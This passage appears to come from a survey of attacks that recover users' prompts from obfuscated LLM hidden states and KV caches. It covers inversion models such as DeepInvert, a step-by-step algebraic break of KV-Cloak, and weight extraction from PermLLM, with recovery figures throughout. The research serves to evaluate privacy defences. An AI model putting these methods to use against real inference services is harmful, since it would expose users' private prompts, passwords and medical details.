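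The trained attack Embed Parrot uses the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 to turn hidden states from late layers back into input embeddings, which the attacker can then look up to find the tokens. It raised the F1 score to 66 on Llama 2 7B and from 40 to 75 on ChatGLM-6B. It did best on financial text similar to its training data.

These hidden states were not shuffled or disguised, and the matching attack has since recovered nearly every prompt from such states, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

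### Hidden states that cluster by token

Centaur's designers argued that context protects the user, because the hidden state for "cat" changes with the words before it. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, compared the hidden states for "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with those for the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, the states differed a lot at the fourth token ("dog" or "cat"), but only slightly at the later tokens, where the words were the same but the context differed.

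They write the hidden state of the token tᵢ as

eᵢ = g(tᵢ) + ε(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where g depends on the token itself and ε, the effect of everything before it, is much smaller. The states for "the" therefore form a cluster, wherever "the" appears, and the states for "which" form another.

If the clusters are far enough apart, an attacker can recover the prompt by classifying each vector separately. Luo, Yu and Xiao trained a small six-layer network that predicts a token from its hidden state alone. A mistake on one token therefore doesn't affect the next, whereas in the matching attack one wrong token can make the rest of the recovery fail.

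They tested this on a local copy of Petals, a system in which volunteers each run a few layers of a large model. The attacker hosts some of the layers and receives other people's hidden states. The attacker can also send its own text through the system but doesn't know the weights of layers that others host. The attack has three versions, which differ in what else the attacker has:

- In the first, the attacker can send unlimited text and has a collection that resembles the victim's prompts. About 200 examples of each token were enough.
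- In the second, the attacker's text comes from a different source. A network trained on GPT-2's late hidden states for Wikipedia text identified 98% of tokens in other Wikipedia text but only 61% in a set of questions, largely because about a quarter of the tokens in the questions were missing from its training data. The attacker fills the gaps by putting each missing token after random sequences of other tokens, 256 times.
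- In the third, the attacker has no text and can send only a limited number of tokens, perhaps one for each entry in the vocabulary. It labels the victim's states that lie clearly closest to one known example, trains a network on the enlarged set, and uses a language model to choose among five candidates for each token that remains.

The table shows the percentage of tokens they recovered from the version of Llama 3.2 with about one billion weights.

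| Attacker's resources | Victim's text | After layer 1 | After layer 9 | After layer 16, the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited queries, similar text | Same source as the attacker's | over 90 | over 90 | over 90 |
| Unlimited queries, different text | Requests containing names and dates | 92.1 | 89.5 | 81.1 |
| 16 queries per vocabulary entry, no text | Wikipedia | 95.0 | 70.1 | 33.4 |
| 1 query per vocabulary entry, no text | Wikipedia | 87.5 | 51.2 | 12.7 |

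Luo, Yu and Xiao say in summary that the first two versions exceed 90%, but on the requests containing names and dates, the second did so in only 6 of the 12 combinations of model and layer they report.

The clusters spread out and overlap in later layers, which hurts the third version most because it has so few examples of each. But the third version needs far fewer query tokens. Attacking Microsoft's Phi-3.5 took 32,064 at the smallest budget, compared with 2.4 million for the first version and 73 million for the second. At OpenAI's GPT-4o prices at the time, those tokens would cost 8 cents, $6 and $183 respectively.

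Context therefore gives much less protection than Centaur's designers thought, at least when the entries are in a known order. Luo, Yu and Xiao did not test shuffled states. Their attacker trains on vectors from the same system that processes the victim's prompts, so using the same fixed shuffle for every user should make no difference. Recovering prompts is harder when the shuffle is secret and the attacker can't train on vectors shuffled the same way.

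### How DeepInvert copes with an unknown secret

*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) presents an inversion attack for that problem. Its main target is ObfusLM, a 2025 scheme from several of the researchers who later designed AloePri. ObfusLM renumbers the vocabulary, groups tokens into clusters and blends the vectors within each cluster. A parameter, ε, controls the randomness, and smaller values give more protection.

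Renumbering alone does little against an inversion model, because the model takes vectors as input, not token numbers. The blending is more of an obstacle. Huang and colleagues found that it moved the vector for "audience" so far that the original was no longer among its five nearest neighbors. An attacker who simulates ObfusLM with different random choices also gets different blends from the victim's. InvBert learned to identify the attacker's blends almost perfectly but misidentified most of the victim's, and its accuracy on the victim's blends fell as training continued.

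DeepInvert uses the large supply of the victim's own vectors that the server also holds. The server doesn't know which tokens these vectors stand for, so it can't calculate the cross-entropy loss, but it can still train on them.

The attacker simulates several secrets by running seven copies of ObfusLM, each with different random choices, and trains the network on vectors from all of them. A rule that works for only one set of blends no longer reduces the loss much, so the network has to rely on features that the copies share.

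**Masked views.** The attacker replaces a random 20% of the vectors in each training prompt with a placeholder. If the vector for "knee" is masked, the network has to infer it from the surrounding vectors. This trains the network to use context, which changes less between secrets than any single vector does.

**Consistency training.** For the victim's unlabelled vectors, the attacker makes two masked versions of the same prompt, one with about 20% of the vectors missing and one with about 40%. The network's predictions for the two should agree, since both come from the same text. If p is the prediction from the lightly masked version and q the one from the heavily masked version, the loss at each position is

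Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v)),

where the sum runs over tokens v. It is zero when p and q are equal. Training therefore pulls the harder prediction toward the easier one, without anyone knowing the right answer.

**Soft labels.** FixMatch, a standard version of consistency training, uses only the most likely prediction as the label. It was designed for images, where the first guess is often right. Here the first guess is often wrong at the start, although the correct token is usually among the top 100. DeepInvert therefore keeps the probabilities of the 500 most likely tokens to avoid discarding the correct one too early.

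**A slowly updated teacher.** If one network produced both predictions, it would be chasing a target that moved with every update, and its training could collapse. DeepInvert uses two copies. The student learns in the usual way, while the teacher, which makes the predictions from the lightly masked version, changes slowly:

new teacher = 0.998 × old teacher + 0.002 × student.

At this rate, it takes about 350 steps for half of the teacher's old weights to be replaced.

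The attacker alternates between the two kinds of training. In the first pass through the data, 30% of the steps use the victim's vectors, and the share rises to 70% by the last pass. Huang and colleagues found that adding the two losses at every step worked less well. They attribute this to the losses pulling the weights in different directions.

### How much did DeepInvert recover?

In the main test, the victim's text came from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and the model was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. With ε at 0.1, the value ObfusLM's designers recommend, DeepInvert's first guess was right for 73.5% of tokens, compared with 26.2% for InvBert, the best earlier attack.

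Masking explains most of the improvement. All four versions in this table used seven simulated secrets and the victim's unlabelled vectors:

| Version | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| FixMatch, without masked views or soft labels | 37.7% |
| Soft labels only | 39.3% |
| Masked views only | 70.2% |
| Both | 73.5% |

InvBert used only one simulated secret and half as many passes through the data as DeepInvert, so part of the gap comes from DeepInvert's more extensive training. With one secret and the same number of passes as InvBert, DeepInvert still recovered more than 60%.

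A more important condition is that the unlabelled vectors included those of the very prompts under attack. When Huang and colleagues left those prompts out, recovery depended on how many others the attacker had:

| Unlabelled prompts available in training | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 34.4% |
| 50 | 40.2% |
| 1,821 | 54.5% |
| 1,821, plus the prompts under attack | 73.5% |

The last row is realistic for a server that stores everything it receives and has time to train on it. The third row is a better guide to what the attacker could read as soon as a new prompt arrives.

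In the other tests, the attacker's labelled text also came from the same dataset as the victim's. When the attacker used random Wikipedia sentences instead, recovery fell from 73.5% to 47.1%, and InvBert's recovery fell to 18.4%.

The attack also works on larger models. For medical exam questions sent to Llama 3 8B with ε at 1, DeepInvert recovered 80.4% of tokens and InvBert 45.7%. On Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 85.2% and 57.5%. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 to mark sensitive tokens, such as names, diagnoses and measurements. On Llama, DeepInvert recovered 76.9% of these, close to its 80.4% rate for all tokens.

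An example from the Llama test shows what 80% can mean in practice. The recovered text correctly describes a 32-year-old woman who came to an emergency department and took fluoxetine for a depressive disorder. But it changes the disorder from major to minor, replaces her nausea with diarrhea, and gives her pulse as 110 instead of 132. The mistakes are mostly fluent and medically plausible, so a reader would have trouble telling which details are correct.

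### Which defenses fell, and which held?

Huang and colleagues attacked nine schemes, including ObfusLM and SentinelLMs, which both rely on renumbering. SentinelLMs also applies a glide reflection, which mirrors points and then slides them. InvBert and DeepInvert both recovered at least 99.8% of tokens from SentinelLMs. Even looking up each vector's nearest neighbor among the public embeddings recovered 87.2% on RoBERTa and 95.0% on BERT, about the same as with no protection.

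The next table gives results for RoBERTa on the film reviews. Accuracy is how often the protected model correctly classified a review as positive or negative, and the last three columns show the percentage of tokens each attack recovered.

| Scheme | Main method | Accuracy | Nearest neighbor | InvBert | DeepInvert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | | 95.4% | 90.1 | 100 | 100 |
| SentinelLMs | Renumbering, glide reflection | 94.7% | 87.2 | 99.8 | 100 |
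| Datamix | Mixing vectors | 90.0% | 1.4 | 81.9 | 93.8 |
| TextObfuscator | Clustering and noise | 90.7% | 0 | 79.3 | 91.6 |
| Custext | Replacing tokens | 93.0% | 81.1 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Santext | Replacing tokens | 84.6% | 56.6 | 76.2 | 84.4 |
| ObfusLM, ε = 0.1 | Renumbering, blending | 86.4% | 17.5 | 26.2 | 73.5 |

Datamix and TextObfuscator stop the nearest-neighbor attack almost completely but do little to stop an inversion model. A designer who tested only the nearest-neighbor attack would have thought them very safe. DeepInvert gains least on Custext and Santext, which randomly replace some tokens before the model processes them. The vector for a replaced token no longer represents the original, so an attacker can only guess the original token from context.

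The defenses that worked, CAPE and DP-Forward, rescale each set of vectors and then add noise under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much the output can reveal about the input. A larger ε again allows more leakage. On the film reviews, some settings kept the model useful while limiting what DeepInvert recovered. Judging whether a review is positive takes only a general impression of the sentence, which can survive noise that hides individual words.

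The protected models failed at tasks that depend on individual words. With ε between 1 and 15, they scored zero under both schemes at finding the names of people, places and organizations in news text. On the medical questions, DP-Forward limited DeepInvert to recovering 8.4% of tokens on Llama, but the protected model's answers shared almost no words with the correct ones.

Whether noise protects a prompt can also depend on the model. Against DPNR, another scheme that adds noise, DeepInvert recovered 95.3% of tokens from Llama 3 8B but only 33.1% from Qwen3.5-27B at the same setting. The noise was the same size for both models, but Llama's hidden states were about four times larger, so the noise affected them less. This much noise also made Qwen's answers useless.

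Huang and colleagues conclude that such schemes need rethinking and suggest combining them with cryptography. All three researchers work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and helped develop BumbleBee, a cryptographic system for private inference. They therefore have some stake in the conclusion, but the tokens they recovered are strong evidence against most of the schemes at the settings they tested.

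### What about a fresh shuffle for every token?

These results don't carry over to every kind of permutation. DeepInvert undoes vocabulary permutations, mixing and noise. None of the nine schemes shuffles the entries within a hidden state, let alone with a new shuffle for each token, as a combined permutation does. (Huang and colleagues also left out AloePri, which Lin and colleagues had tested against inversion models themselves, because its code is not public.)

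Blending and noise leave each entry in its place. If the 700th entry tends to be large for "audience", it will usually still be fairly large after blending "audience" with "crowd". A fresh shuffle removes this regularity. Suppose a network starts by multiplying the entries of a vector x by weights w and adding up the results. Averaged over all shuffles of x, the total is

(w₁ + … + w_d)(x₁ + … + x_d) / d.

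This average depends on x only through the sum of its entries. A network with more layers can learn other features that don't depend on order, such as the largest entry, but it would have to learn from examples to ignore order.

An attacker could make the inversion model ignore the order of entries by sorting every vector before training, or by using a network that applies the same function to each entry and adds up the outputs. Both methods are fairly obvious, but there appears to be no published attack that trains an inversion model on hidden states with a fresh shuffle for every token. The closest is Centaur's test of the SIP attack, which used one fixed shuffle and did not adapt the attack to it.

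It's hard to predict how well a sorted version would work. The matching attack shows that sorted hidden states contain enough information to identify tokens, but it compares the observed state with a candidate computed after the same earlier words, so it can rely on tiny differences. An inversion model has to identify "knee" after a combination of words that may not have appeared in its training data, and those words also change the hidden state.

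The clusters that Luo, Yu and Xiao found may not stay distinct after sorting either. Suppose "the" gives states near (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1) and "which" gives states near (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0). A network can easily tell them apart from the first two entries, but after sorting, both are near (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9). Real hidden states have thousands of entries and are unlikely to match this closely, but sorting will still bring clusters closer together. A network that reads all of a prompt's sorted rows at once could partly compensate by using context. No one has tried this yet, so the only evidence against fresh shuffles comes from the matching attack.

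### Training or searching?

The matching attack and inversion models have different requirements, so the better choice depends on the scheme.

| | Matching attack | DeepInvert |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Some public text to set a threshold | Thousands of labelled examples and, ideally, many of the victim's vectors |
| Preparation | Little | 2 to 10 hours on one chip for small models, 24 to 48 hours on four for large ones |
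| Time per prompt | About two minutes for 50 tokens | One pass through the network |
| Secrets it has overcome | Shuffles of entries and rows | Renumbering, blending and some kinds of noise |
| Best-known result | At least 97.6% of prompts perfect under a combined permutation | 73.5% of tokens on ObfusLM |

The gap between the results in the last row is larger than it looks, because if DeepInvert's errors were independent, it would recover a 20-token prompt perfectly only about 0.2% of the time. The matching attack also lets the attacker check the answer, since the distance jumps after a wrong token. An inversion model's probabilities give some idea of its confidence, but they can be wrong in the same way as its guesses, particularly when the victim's secret differs from the simulated ones.

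Training an inversion model takes 7 to 10 hours, in which time the matching attack could run on 210 to 300 prompts of 50 tokens. An inversion model could therefore save time for a server with millions of prompts to read. But to get the higher recovery rate that comes from training on the target prompts themselves, the attacker has to train again for each new batch.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained inversion model with a different kind of search on unshuffled states. The search adjusts an artificial input until the language model reproduces the observed hidden states, much like Słowikowski and Majewski's method. The inversion model uses T5, an older Google model, to translate the hidden states into the prompt.

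The inversion model worked best on short prompts like those it had trained on. It recovered 61.4% of these prompts, which averaged 26 tokens, exactly from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. On two other datasets, it recovered 13.0% of prompts averaging 89 tokens and none of those averaging 177. Accuracy also varied with subject. A version trained on general requests to Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 91 on questions about mental health, but at best 60 on programming problems.

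The search needs no training text and works better on long prompts than the inversion model. It recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with an F1 score of 87. Dong and colleagues found that the search inserts stray tokens, sometimes from other languages, but keeps most of the text. The inversion model produces clean prose but may leave out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of a long prompt.

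Trained inversion models withstand noise better than search does. Dong and colleagues' search recovered nothing meaningful even with the least noise they added for differential privacy, while their inversion model kept working at noise levels that only mildly reduced the protected model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran the same search against ObfusLM. It recovered 16.4% of tokens from the film reviews and none from the medical questions on Qwen3.5-27B.

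The matching attack is less fragile than that search because it only has to pick the closest of a fixed list of candidates. Thomas and colleagues report that it remains effective against several noise-based defenses. But to test the candidate "audience" against ObfusLM's blending, the attacker would have to know which other tokens the client had mixed into that token's vector, and sorting can't reveal them the way it undoes a shuffle.

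An attacker might also combine the two approaches. The matching attack spends most of its time testing wrong candidates, and an inversion model that usually has the right token in its top 100 could supply a short list. The attacker would then test each candidate on the list exactly, which would catch the model's plausible mistakes. This works only if the attacker can cancel or work out the scheme's secret and the inversion model can predict tokens from the altered vectors.

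## What happens when a fresh shuffle is combined with secrets that are reused?

KV-Cloak, a scheme for protecting a model's stored keys and values, draws a new shuffle for every block of data. It also multiplies the data by secret matrices, which change the numbers themselves, so an attacker can't find a match by sorting. But the matrices stay the same across prompts. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) worked out the matrices by sending prompts that repeat a single token, then used them to recover the tokens of 3,000 other prompts.

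### How KV-Cloak hides a cache

A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in its key-value (KV) cache. Serving software splits the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens, and may move them to other machines or cheaper storage. *Shadow in the Cache*, which introduced KV-Cloak, explains that even services that run the model inside protected hardware often keep the cache outside it, because the cache can fill tens or hundreds of gigabytes. Whoever runs the storage can then read the cache.

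Ordinary encryption would prevent this, but KV-Cloak's designers found it too slow. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, KV-Cloak took 0.015 seconds per gigabyte, while encryption took about 3.0 seconds, nearly as long as the 3.4 seconds needed to calculate the cache.

Suppose a block holds b tokens, and V is the table of their value vectors, with b rows and d columns. KV-Cloak disguises V in four steps:

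1. It rotates every row by multiplying the table by a secret d-by-d matrix, M.
2. It adds a marker, a, to one of the rows. The marker is a vector of large positive numbers.
3. It shuffles the rows with a new random permutation, P.
4. It mixes the rows by multiplying the table by a secret b-by-b matrix, S, so that each stored row is a weighted sum of all the shuffled rows.

The storage operator sees

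C = SP(VM + A),

where A is a table of zeros except for the marker row. Each attention head has its own secrets. Only P changes from block to block.

The marker lets the system read its own cache without storing P. After reversing the row mix, the system identifies the marker by its size and subtracts it. The rows can stay shuffled because attention sums contributions from all the earlier tokens, and the total is the same in any order as long as each value stays with its key.

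KV-Cloak's security depends on the shuffle. Its designers first considered a version with only S and M, and showed that an attacker who can choose prompts would break it. The difference between the disguised versions of two blocks, V₁ and V₂, is S(V₁ − V₂)M, and an attacker who knows the original blocks can recover S and M from enough such differences. A new shuffle in every block prevents this, because the attacker no longer knows which rows to compare. The designers therefore multiply their estimate of the attacker's work by b!, the number of possible row orders, and call a brute-force attack infeasible.

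For blocks of 16 tokens, b! is about 2 × 10^13, far less than the numbers quoted for STIP and Centaur. With 128 entries per value vector, the designers' formula gives roughly 6 × 10^18 operations for a search, ignoring constant factors. A modern AI chip could perform these in about a day. Blocks of 64 tokens would make such a search infeasible, but Yi and colleagues don't need one.

### A prompt that cancels the shuffle

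Suppose the attacker sends a prompt that repeats "knee" for many blocks. In the first layer of models such as Llama and Qwen, a token's value vector depends only on the token. The model looks up the embedding, normalizes it and multiplies it by a weight matrix. Attention has not yet mixed in other tokens, and these models add position information only to queries and keys. Every row of V is therefore the same, so shuffling the rows changes nothing.

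Only the marker still moves, and it can end up in any of b rows, so the b! shuffles produce just b different outputs. For a block of 16 tokens, the attacker has to consider 16 possibilities instead of 20.9 trillion.

KV-Cloak's designers noticed that repeated tokens would make the shuffle invisible, and added A partly to prevent this. In the official code, however, A has a single nonzero row, which shows only where that row went. Yi and colleagues calculate that k different marker rows in a block of size b would give b!/(b − k)! outputs, or 3,360 for three marker rows in a block of 16. Their method of recovering the secrets covers only the single-row marker.

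### Solving for the secrets

A block with three rows and two columns is enough to show the algebra. Let the value vector for "knee" be v = (6, 3). Let M be a quarter turn, which changes v to w = (−3, 6), and let the marker be a = (18, 24). The row mix is

S = ⅓ ×

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 |

S is an orthogonal matrix, so its columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. The attacker knows v, that S is orthogonal, and that the marker's entries are positive, but nothing else.

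Before the row mix, two rows of the block are (−3, 6) and the third, which has the marker, is (15, 30). There are six ways to shuffle these rows but only three different results. After the row mix, the attacker sees one of these outputs:

| Output | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 1, 18 | 11, 18 | 11, 18 |
| C₂ | 7, 26 | 5, 10 | −13, −14 |
| C₃ | 7, 26 | −13, −14 | 5, 10 |

If u is the column of row totals of S, and sⱼ is column j of S, each output has the form

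Cⱼ = uw + sⱼa.

The term uw comes from the repeated token and is the same in every output. The attacker can now solve for the secrets one at a time.

To find the marker a, the attacker subtracts C₂ from C₁, which removes uw and leaves (s₁ − s₂)a. The rows of this difference are (−6, −8), (6, 8) and (24, 32), all multiples of (3, 4), so the marker must point in that direction. To find its length, the attacker takes the square root of the sum of the six squared entries, which is 42.4. Any two columns of an orthogonal matrix differ by a vector of length √2, so the marker's length is 42.4/√2 = 30 and the marker is (18, 24).

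The attacker can find the row totals of S by cancelling the marker. Four times the marker's first entry equals three times its second, so multiplying the first column of C₁ by 4 and subtracting 3 times the second removes the marker and leaves −50, −10 and −10. The row totals of S are therefore in the ratio 5 : 1 : 1. Their squares must add up to 3, the number of rows, so the totals are 5/3, 1/3 and 1/3, or the negatives of all three.

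**The rotated token.** The attacker multiplies each row of C₁ by its total and adds the results to get (9, 42). This equals 3w + a, so w = (−3, 6). The negative totals would give w = (−9, −22), which the attacker rejects because it is much longer than v, and a rotation can't change a vector's length.

Removing uw from C₁ leaves (6, 8), (12, 16) and (12, 16), which are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 of the marker. Those fractions are a column of the row mix S. The other two outputs give the other columns, though the attacker can't tell which column comes first.

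**The rotation.** The attacker knows that (6, 3) became (−3, 6), so M is a quarter turn.

In a real model, a value vector might have 64 entries, which M rotates in 32 pairs. One known token gives the angle for every pair. If M were an unrestricted orthogonal matrix, one token would not determine it. But the first four steps don't depend on the pairs, so an attacker could presumably repeat the process with 64 suitable tokens and solve for all of M. Yi and colleagues did not need to try this.

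### How many tokens does the attacker have to send?

The attacker can't choose where the marker lands, so they have to keep sending repeated tokens until all b outputs have appeared. For b = 16, this takes 54 blocks on average, or about 870 tokens. The blocks can come from several prompts, as long as the repeated token and KV-Cloak's secrets stay the same.

Yi and colleagues tested 100 sets of secrets on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba that stores keys and values for two heads. The attacker needed a full set of outputs for both heads to work out the secrets, a step called calibration. Calibration never succeeded with 512 tokens or fewer, but it succeeded in 60 of 100 trials with 1,024 tokens and in all 100 with 2,048. If the two heads' shuffles are independent, the chance of seeing every output for both with 1,024 tokens is about 59%, which fits the results. Calibration succeeded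 in every trial that produced a full set of outputs.

Because of rounding, blocks with the same marker position don't give exactly the same output, so the attacker has to group similar outputs. This was easy because, in every test, the smallest distance between groups was more than 1,300 times the largest distance within one. The marker separates the groups by making outputs from different groups differ by √2 times its length. KV-Cloak makes the marker several times larger than the data so that its own decoder can find it, which also helps the attacker.

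### From disguised blocks to tokens

The attacker can now undo the disguise on a block from someone else's prompt. The marker's position in that block is unknown, so the attacker tries each column sⱼ in turn and calculates

Y = Sᵀ(C − sⱼa)Mᵀ.

If the column is correct, the rows of Y are the original value vectors in an unknown order. Otherwise, parts of the marker remain and corrupt the result.

The attacker tells the two apart with a dictionary of first-layer value vectors, calculated from the public model for every token in the vocabulary. For each version of Y, the attacker finds the dictionary entry closest in direction to each row, then keeps the version with the best overall match. This gives the block's token multiset (its tokens and their counts). The attacker does not need to rebuild the prompt from left to right, so an error in one block would not affect the next.

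Yi and colleagues ran the official KV-Cloak code on eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They used blocks of 16 tokens on every model and also tried blocks of 8 and 32 on the smallest, making thirteen configurations. The target prompts were 3,000 English messages, 32 to 767 tokens long, from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. All 116,571,072 recovered tokens were correct.

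That total counts each token many times, because Yi and colleagues attacked every head separately and disguised each prompt twice with different shuffles. For Qwen2.5-0.5B with 16-token blocks, the prompts contained about 780,000 distinct token positions. The total also leaves out incomplete blocks of up to 15 tokens at the end of a prompt. Neither detail weakens the result much, since there were no errors on any model.

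In a test on 602 of the prompts, the attack also recovered every scored token from caches produced by vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. It still worked when KV-Cloak folded M into the model's weights, as the designers recommend for speed. When an optional setting rescaled the data, the attack needed only a small change to the calibration. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability on November 17, 2026.

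The designers' own tests had missed this. They ran the three attacks from *Shadow in the Cache* on disguised caches, and the recovered text was no better than random. As with Centaur, those attacks treated the disguised values like ordinary ones, without first working out the secrets.

### Putting the tokens back in order

The attacker knows the order of the blocks but not the order of the tokens inside each one. Yi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B to find a plausible order with a beam search, which builds the text of a block one token at a time. At each step, the search extends each partial text with every token left in the multiset and keeps the 16 versions with the highest probability under the language model. The model's input also includes up to 80 tokens of the text already rebuilt from earlier blocks.

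They compared this with simpler methods on the 602 prompts. To measure similarity, they used a separate model to turn each original text and its reconstruction into vectors. A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction.

| Ordering method | Tokens in the right position | Prompts exactly right | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order within each block | 7.7% | 0 | 0.817 |
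| Language model, each block alone | 11.7% | 0 | 0.927 |
| Language model with earlier text | 28.6% | 1 | 0.947 |

Much of the 0.947 similarity reflects which words are present, since randomly ordered tokens already score 0.817. The position score may understate the recovery, because one misplaced word can shift all the tokens after it. Still, an attacker who needs the exact wording would usually not get it from this search.

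A stronger language model might do better. Yi and colleagues also tried two GPT models, but gave them one combined list of tokens for the whole prompt instead of a list for each block. The better of the two rebuilt four of the 602 texts exactly.

The cached keys would give more direct information about order, because these models rotate each key by an amount that depends on its position. But the rotation also gives a repeated token different rows in the key cache, so the shuffle doesn't cancel there.

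### Can the attacker pick out a password?

An attacker may not need the right order to find valuable information. Yi and colleagues made up 100 requests such as "My password is [value]. Please update it." Each contained a password, card number, Social Security number, medical record number, name or address. The attacker knew the rest of the request and had a list of 100 possible values.

The attack program inserted each candidate into the sentence, split the result into tokens and compared them with the recovered multiset. The correct value was the only top match in 95 cases. In the other five, it tied with one other candidate that had the same tokens in a different order. Choosing at random between the tied values gives an expected accuracy of 97.5%, compared with 1% for guessing.

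A real attacker would rarely have a list of 100 passwords that includes the right one. But the test understates the danger in another way, because an attacker who knows the rest of the sentence can remove its tokens from the multiset, leaving only those of the secret value. If a password consists of five different tokens in one block, there are only 120 possible orders. A 16-digit card number would be much harder to put in order if the tokenizer split it into single digits.

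### When the attack stops working

The attack works only if the attacker's calibration uses the same secrets as the victim's prompt. When Yi and colleagues replaced S, M and a but kept the old calibration, recovery fell from 100% to 0.412%. Calibrating again restored it to 100%. New secrets therefore protect a prompt only if the attacker can't send repeated tokens under them.

The tested code creates its secrets the first time it runs and keeps them for all later blocks. *Shadow in the Cache* leaves the problem of replacing them efficiently to future work. A storage operator who is also an ordinary customer of the service could meet the conditions, but Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services use the same secrets for different customers' prompts.

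The attack is also limited to first-layer values. In deeper layers, a value also depends on earlier tokens, so a dictionary with one entry per token no longer works. The start marker also makes the values of repeated tokens differ in these layers. In models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector to each embedding, the value of "knee" varies with its position even in the first layer.

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) avoids reusing secrets. Trusted hardware sends hidden states to a faster, untrusted chip for the largest matrix multiplications. For each batch, it first mixes rows from several users' prompts using a new random matrix. An attacker who calibrates on one batch therefore learns nothing about the next matrix. The trusted hardware also checks for large numbers of repeated tokens and adds random ones to disrupt them.

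New matrices still leak some information. Belikov and Fedotov point out that if the mixing matrix is orthogonal, an attacker can multiply the mixed table by its transpose to learn how the original columns vary together. Orthogonal mixing also leaves the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between rows unchanged, so the attacker can calculate them. To obscure both, Belikov and Fedotov add random rows with large entries to each batch, or use a matrix that isn't orthogonal.

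Yi and colleagues tested how much the eigenvalues reveal in a variant of KV-Cloak's disguise, without any calibration. The attacker had to pick the right block of 16 tokens from 100 candidates. Using only the eigenvalues, the attacker identified 258 of 602 blocks from a Qwen model and 402 of 602 from a Llama model. Guessing would have identified about six for each model.

### Do other fresh shuffles collapse in the same way?

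Yi and colleagues report the same collapse in two other "defenses". One is the token-order permutation in the code that Thomas and colleagues published. Thomas and colleagues shuffled the rows to test their own attack, so calling this a defense is misleading. Their actual defense, Cascade, divides the tokens among several parties.

The other is PermLLM, which also shuffles the entries within each row. This extra shuffle keeps the raw outputs distinct, but once the attacker sorts the entries in each row, a start marker followed by b − 1 copies of one token again gives only b arrangements. These tests confirm that repeated tokens cancel a row shuffle, but they don't give the attacker a new way to read prompts, because neither shuffle is combined with a reused row mix or rotation to solve for.

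PermLLM does reuse another secret, the model's weights, which the shuffle is meant to hide from the user. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar trick to extract weights in this kind of scheme. Their attacker is a user who collects vectors that are nearly equal but shuffled differently. Suppose one is (0.900, 0.100, 0.200, −0.500) and the next is (0.201, −0.499, 0.101, 0.901). The user can match the 0.900 in the first to the 0.901 in the second, and the other entries the same way.

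Li and colleagues rely on small random rounding errors in the secret-sharing calculation, which produce slightly different vectors from the same input. Changing a word in the prompt would usually alter the vectors too much to line them up. Once the user has lined up enough vectors from before and after a linear step, they can solve a system of equations for the weights. The recovered weights have their rows and columns in an unknown order but perform the same calculation. On GPT-2 and the even smaller Pythia-70M, the queries cost about one dollar.

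## What must the attacker know about the model?

The matching attack's near-perfect recovery rates come from tests in which the attacker had an exact copy of the model's weights. Other attackers may have only shuffled weights, a related public model or a stream of renumbered tokens. The table lists attackers from best equipped to worst equipped.

| What the attacker has | Attacks that can run | What else the attacker needs | Evidence |
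|---|---|---|---|
| The exact public weights | Matching attack, embedding-table matching, inversion models | A little public text to set a threshold, or a lot to train an inversion model | Thomas and colleagues recovered at least 97.6% of prompts under a combined permutation |
| Only shuffled weights, as in STIP and Centaur | Matching attack, using the shuffled weights | The tokens' starting vectors, and a way to tell which word each one stands for | Thomas and colleagues argue that this works but did not run it |
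| The public base of a private fine-tuned model | Search, using an adjusted copy of the base | Hidden states for text that the attacker submits | Dong and colleagues tested this on unshuffled states |
| The architecture and sample text | Inversion model | Permission to send the sample text through the victim's system | Luo, Yu and Xiao recovered over 90% of tokens from unshuffled states, using text like the victim's |
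| Only renumbered tokens | Frequency matching, decipherment models | A large amount of similar text | Lin and colleagues' best test put the right token among 100 candidates 16.51% of the time |

The fourth attacker needs that permission because knowing that a model has 32 layers and having a million sentences doesn't provide any vectors to pair with the sentences. DeepInvert avoids this problem by simulating the scheme, but the attacker needs the public model to do so.

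### When does the attacker have the exact weights?

Thomas and colleagues assume, among other things, that the attacker has access to the model's weights. This assumption holds whenever someone rents a server to run an open model, because the server's operator can download the same weights.

The attacker also usually knows the model's weights when several computers share the work of running it. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) explains that these systems mostly use open models, because a developer who used a private model would reveal its weights to every participant. Dong and colleagues say that in PETAL, which splits a model's layers among servers, each server must know all the weights to choose which layers to run.

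Public weights also let an attacker make training examples without contacting the victim. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack on models that run on small devices. The attacker estimates a hidden state from the device's physical behavior, then uses an inversion model to reconstruct the prompt. To train the inversion model, the researchers ran public text through their own copy of Llama 3.2 1B and recorded 2.68 million pairs of prompts and hidden states.

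If a user applied STIP to an open model, the server could probably work out the shuffle π before any prompt arrived by comparing its shuffled weights with the public originals. Sorting and matching rows should work on other weight matrices as well as on embedding tables.

The assumption is more doubtful for the intended uses of STIP, PermLLM and Centaur, because all three schemes are meant to hide the developer's weights as well as the user's prompt. In PermLLM, for example, Zheng and colleagues publish only the position information and the scaling weights for layer normalization, which make up less than 0.01% of the model.

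### Can shuffled weights replace the originals?

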